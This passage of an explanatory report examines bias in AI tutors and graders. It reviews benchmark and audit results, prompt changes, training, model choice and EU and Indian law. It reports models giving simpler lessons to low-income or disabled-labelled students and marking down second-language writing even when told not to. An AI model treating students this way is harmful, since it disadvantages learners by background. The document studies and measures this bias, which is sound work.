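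The bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that reverse the stereotype. A model that gives 50 stereotyped answers, 20 reversed ones and 30 "unknowns" in 100 stories scores 0.30. The eight open models averaged 0.05 when the story named the groups and 0.32 when it only hinted at them. When the story had irrelevant details instead of hints, such as a blue pen, the models nearly always answered "unknown", so the hints must have caused the difference.

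One explanation is that training has taught models to be careful around words such as "Muslim" or "Dalit". Deleting the word but leaving the hints would then remove what prompts that care. The benchmark's results may not carry over fully to tutoring, because it puts the hint right before the question, under the heading "Background", while a student's hints are scattered through a conversation. The benchmark also doesn't cover race, because the people who checked the hints didn't agree well enough on any of those about race.

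Software can replace names with numbers before an essay reaches the model, but writing style is much harder to hide. A program could rewrite every essay in standard English first. However, it might also clarify a muddled argument or obscure a good one, and the mark would then partly reflect the program's changes.

### Keeping the need without the label

Some labels carry information that a student wants the tutor to have. A student with dyslexia may need shorter paragraphs, a blind student needs a description of the circuit diagram, and a student who has just left a Hindi-medium school may want plainer English. If the software hides all labels from the tutor, these students get lessons they can't use.

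The solution is to describe what the student needs instead of naming the student's group. The instruction "Use short sentences and keep all the steps of the argument" specifies what to change and what to keep, but a model given only "Hindi-medium" has to infer both. "Disabled" is even less useful because it doesn't name any need. A student who uses a wheelchair has no reason to want easier physics, yet GPT-4o-mini wrote simpler explanations for students labelled disabled.

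### Asking the student

With a few lines of instruction, developers can have an AI tutor ask questions to find out what a student knows. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) describes a high-school tutor that switches among 20 sets of teaching instructions. One set directs the model to ask brief diagnostic questions and includes the line "Do not assume what the student already knows."

None of the education audits has tested whether such questions narrow the gap between groups, but there is some evidence that questions help students learn. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), learners with little prior knowledge either answered a tutor's guiding questions or received only explanations. Those who answered questions did better on the skills they had practised, though not on related skills. Adding an explanation of the learner's own mistake to a generic explanation brought no detectable gain.

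The second result suggests that a tutor loses little by starting everyone with the same explanation, at least when the students are beginners. This may not hold for advanced students, who were not included in the experiment and are the most likely to find a standard introduction too easy.

One question won't place everyone correctly. If 80 percent of prepared students and 20 percent of unprepared ones can answer it, the tutor misplaces a fifth of each group. If the tutor asks three such questions and requires two right answers, it misplaces about a tenth, provided the answers are independent. Questions have an advantage over labels because a prepared student from a poor family runs the same risk of being misplaced as one from a rich family, as long as the questions work equally well for both.

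A tutoring model should ask questions with short answers that it can check. If it asks a student to "explain what you know about capacitors", it has to interpret prose, and the student's style may affect its judgment. In the marking experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, Qwen gave lower marks for second-language phrasing, even in mathematics.

### Letting the student choose

Gupta and colleagues recommend letting learners choose among several levels but didn't test the idea. A choice would stop the model from imposing a low level, but some students might choose a low level themselves, especially if teachers have always expected little of them. Labels such as "basic" and "advanced" would make this more likely. A tutor could instead describe what each version contains, for example "includes the proof" or "starts with what a capacitor is", and offer the harder version again after a few right answers.

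Developers would have to test this with real students. When Qwen played the student in the ranking task, the gap between high-income and low-income profiles was d = 0.81, the largest income effect in the audit. A trial with simulated students would therefore mostly measure the model's stereotypes about what poor students choose.

### Instructions to ignore background

The simplest change to a prompt is to tell the model to be fair. Jadhav and colleagues told two models grading essays not to penalise style or non-standard English, but both still did. The instructions weren't enough to remove the penalty, and the researchers call this a failure of instructions as a remedy. But the instructions may have reduced the penalty. Every request in the experiment included them, so the results can't show how large the penalty would have been without them.

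Vedula and colleagues did make the comparison, using three changes to the prompt: a fairness instruction, a request to reason step by step, and five worked examples. The table gives the eight open models' average bias scores when the stories only hinted at the group. The caste and wealth columns are averages of the published results for each model.

| Prompt | All six traits | Caste | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
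| Plain question | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Fairness instruction | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Five worked examples | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The fairness instruction cut the overall score by 60 percent, though Qwen3-32B's score fell by 97 percent and Qwen 2.5-7B's by only 39 percent. But the instruction also included a sentence, missing from the plain prompt, telling the models to answer "Unknown" if the story didn't contain enough information. That sentence practically gives them the right answer, so some of the improvement may come from it and not from the appeal to fairness.

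A tutor can't give such an answer, because it has to teach something. The nearest equivalent would be to instruct it to ask the student a question when the request doesn't show what the student knows. Simply telling it to ignore background could backfire, because Wang and colleagues found that telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences that matter. The tutor might, for example, ignore a student's request for plainer English.

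### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning cuts the overall bias scores by 57 percent, almost as much as the fairness instruction. Much of that drop occurs because several models began to reverse stereotypes about gender and religion when they reasoned, and those negative scores offset positive ones elsewhere. Ignoring sign, the average size of the bias across all models and traits falls from 0.32 to 0.20, or by a little over a third.

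Reasoning barely helped with caste. The average caste score fell from 0.59 to 0.52. It fell in four models, chiefly Qwen3-32B, where it went from 0.50 to 0.06, and rose slightly in the other four. When the story gave no basis for choosing a person, the models correctly answered "unknown" 56 percent of the time with reasoning, compared with 91 percent with worked examples.

In Zhou and Di Eugenio's experiment, asking models for a written explanation generally reduced racial gaps in their guesses about who had solved a problem. But in the counselling experiment, DeepSeek Reasoner's bias didn't shrink when it saw concrete figures such as grades, while the other models' bias fell toward zero. Reasoning seems to help some models on some tasks, but not consistently enough for a school to rely on it.

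### Worked examples

Worked examples reduced the difference most. When Vedula and colleagues put five stories with their correct answers before each new story, the overall score fell by 84 percent. In their detailed results, caste bias still averaged 0.16 (the text gives 0.19), about two and a half times the average for age (0.07) and more than four times the average for each of the other four traits. These results don't quite support the claim in their abstract that caste bias remained four times as high as bias on any other trait.

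The examples also reduced the caste difference more than claimed, lowering the score by about 70 percent. Most of the remaining difference came from two models, Llama 3.3 70B (0.49) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.31). The other six averaged less than 0.09.

The caste score may be too high. The benchmark's only hint that a person is Dalit is that they are described as someone who "is outcast", while its hints for Brahmins are more specific, such as the janeu or a family of priests. In ordinary English, an outcast is anyone whom others have rejected, so a model that picks the outcast as the likely criminal may be reacting to that meaning rather than to caste.

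The examples may also have taught the models mainly to answer "unknown". Vedula and colleagues included stories that do contain the answer, which should reveal a model that has become too cautious. But they left every "unknown" out of the accuracy score for those stories, so a model could decline to answer most of them and still score close to 100 percent.

Tutoring would require different examples, such as the same problem explained to a rich student and a poor student with every step included for both. Developers could check the effect of the examples by running the same profiles with and without them and comparing the lessons' content.

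### Further training

A prompt has to be repeated in every conversation, while training changes the model itself. The results so far suggest that training reduces the biases it targets but may not reduce others. About half of all research on bias in language models is about gender, according to Vedula and colleagues, and gender had the lowest implicit bias score of the six traits. Caste has been studied far less and had the highest score even when the stories named the group.

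Training a model to teach well doesn't necessarily make it treat students more equally. Zhao and colleagues found that TutorRL-7B, a version of Qwen with extra training in teaching, had larger first-language gaps than Qwen in all three subjects, although the gaps in the tone of its corrections were smaller in physics and chemistry. Its training didn't reward equal treatment, so this isn't evidence against training for fairness. Vedula and colleagues cite Borah and Mihalcea (2024), who substantially reduced implicit bias triggered by names by training models further and having them reflect on their own answers. Vedula and colleagues suggest that caste bias may need a similar remedy.

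### Choosing another model

Researchers disagree about whether switching models helps. Gupta and colleagues write that switching "provides no meaningful recourse", because all four of their models had the same kinds of bias. Weissburg and colleagues found similar biases in all the leading models they tested. Adamczyk and colleagues, however, found large differences between models. GPT-5.2 was close to neutral, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between its judgments of rich and poor students.

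Part of the disagreement is about what counts as similar. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the bias as comparable across models in one passage and as substantially different in another. The direction of the bias was mostly the same across their models. All four wrote simpler explanations for low-income students, but GPT-OSS 20B reversed the usual pattern for disabled students. Switching models could still help a student, because a small gap is better than a large one in the same direction.

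The models also differ between the two studies. Three of the four models in the audit by Gupta and colleagues come from OpenAI, and all four are older than GPT-5.2. The six in the counselling experiment come from four companies. Newer training may have reduced the bias in some models but not in others.

The type of task may also matter. In the counselling task, a model picks one of four letters, and a company can train it to pick the same letter for every group. An explanation involves hundreds of small choices about words and steps, so a gap there is harder to notice and train away. GPT-5.2 might therefore look neutral as a counsellor but still write simpler lessons for poor students. Neither team tested the same model on both tasks.

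Averages can also make a model look fairer than it is. In the plain version of the *ImplicitBBQ* test with hints, GPT-5-mini has an overall bias score of 0.00, but only because its scores for separate traits, which range from −0.19 for religion to 0.36 for region, cancel out. Ignoring their signs, the scores average 0.17, about half the figure for the open models, so GPT-5-mini is still biased, though less than they are.

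A school can probably reduce the gap by choosing a different model, but only if it tests the models on the task it needs them for. It would have to repeat the test after each update, because bias can change between versions of a model. Jadhav and colleagues cite research on student selection in which even the direction of the bias changed. Most students can't switch models themselves, since the school or the company behind the product chooses the model.

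### Developers' tests

Some developers and nonprofits have published tests of education products, including the audit of Carnegie Learning's tutor, UPchieve's study of marking and Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans. The tests used different methods, so a school can't use the results to compare products.

Zhao and colleagues have released their questions, prompts and scoring rules so that developers can test tutors before putting them in classrooms. They warn that a good result doesn't certify a tutor as fair. A company could easily run the tests, but a school would find it hard, since testing GPT-5-mini on 572 questions took about 126,000 requests and 101 million tokens.

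### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that schools, colleges and training institutions use to assess what level of education a person should receive or can enter. The duties include human oversight and monitoring, and some institutions must also assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a tool that sorts new students into beginner, intermediate and advanced classes as high-risk, even if it only makes recommendations to teachers. The Commission's reason is that the tool could misclassify students and harm their later opportunities. A system that suggests courses to students based on the interests and goals they enter falls outside this category because no institution uses it to make decisions.

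Whether the rules cover a model's advice can depend on who asks for it. A school that has a model recommend honors or remedial classes would probably be using a high-risk system, but a student who asks a chatbot the same question would not. Most audits measure whether a model gives poorer students simpler explanations, and the rules may not cover this at all if the tutor doesn't also grade or place students. A separate category covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, but the draft excludes some of these, such as a pronunciation tutor whose feedback only the learner uses.

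None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 29 June 2026 as the date of the amendment's final approval. Education is among the fields the new date covers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The guidelines are also still a draft. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

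The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick. This matters because a developer that deletes all data on students' race or income can no longer check whether its tutor treats those groups differently. It makes sense to keep such data out of the tutor's prompts and store it separately for audits, under strict access rules.

Article 15 of India's constitution forbids the state to discriminate against citizens on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. The ban applies to public colleges whether a person or a program makes the decision. It doesn't list income or school language, which produced much larger gaps than caste in the Indian audit. A tutor that simplifies its lessons for Hindi-medium students could still disadvantage lower-caste students indirectly, because they are less likely to have gone to English-medium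 schools.
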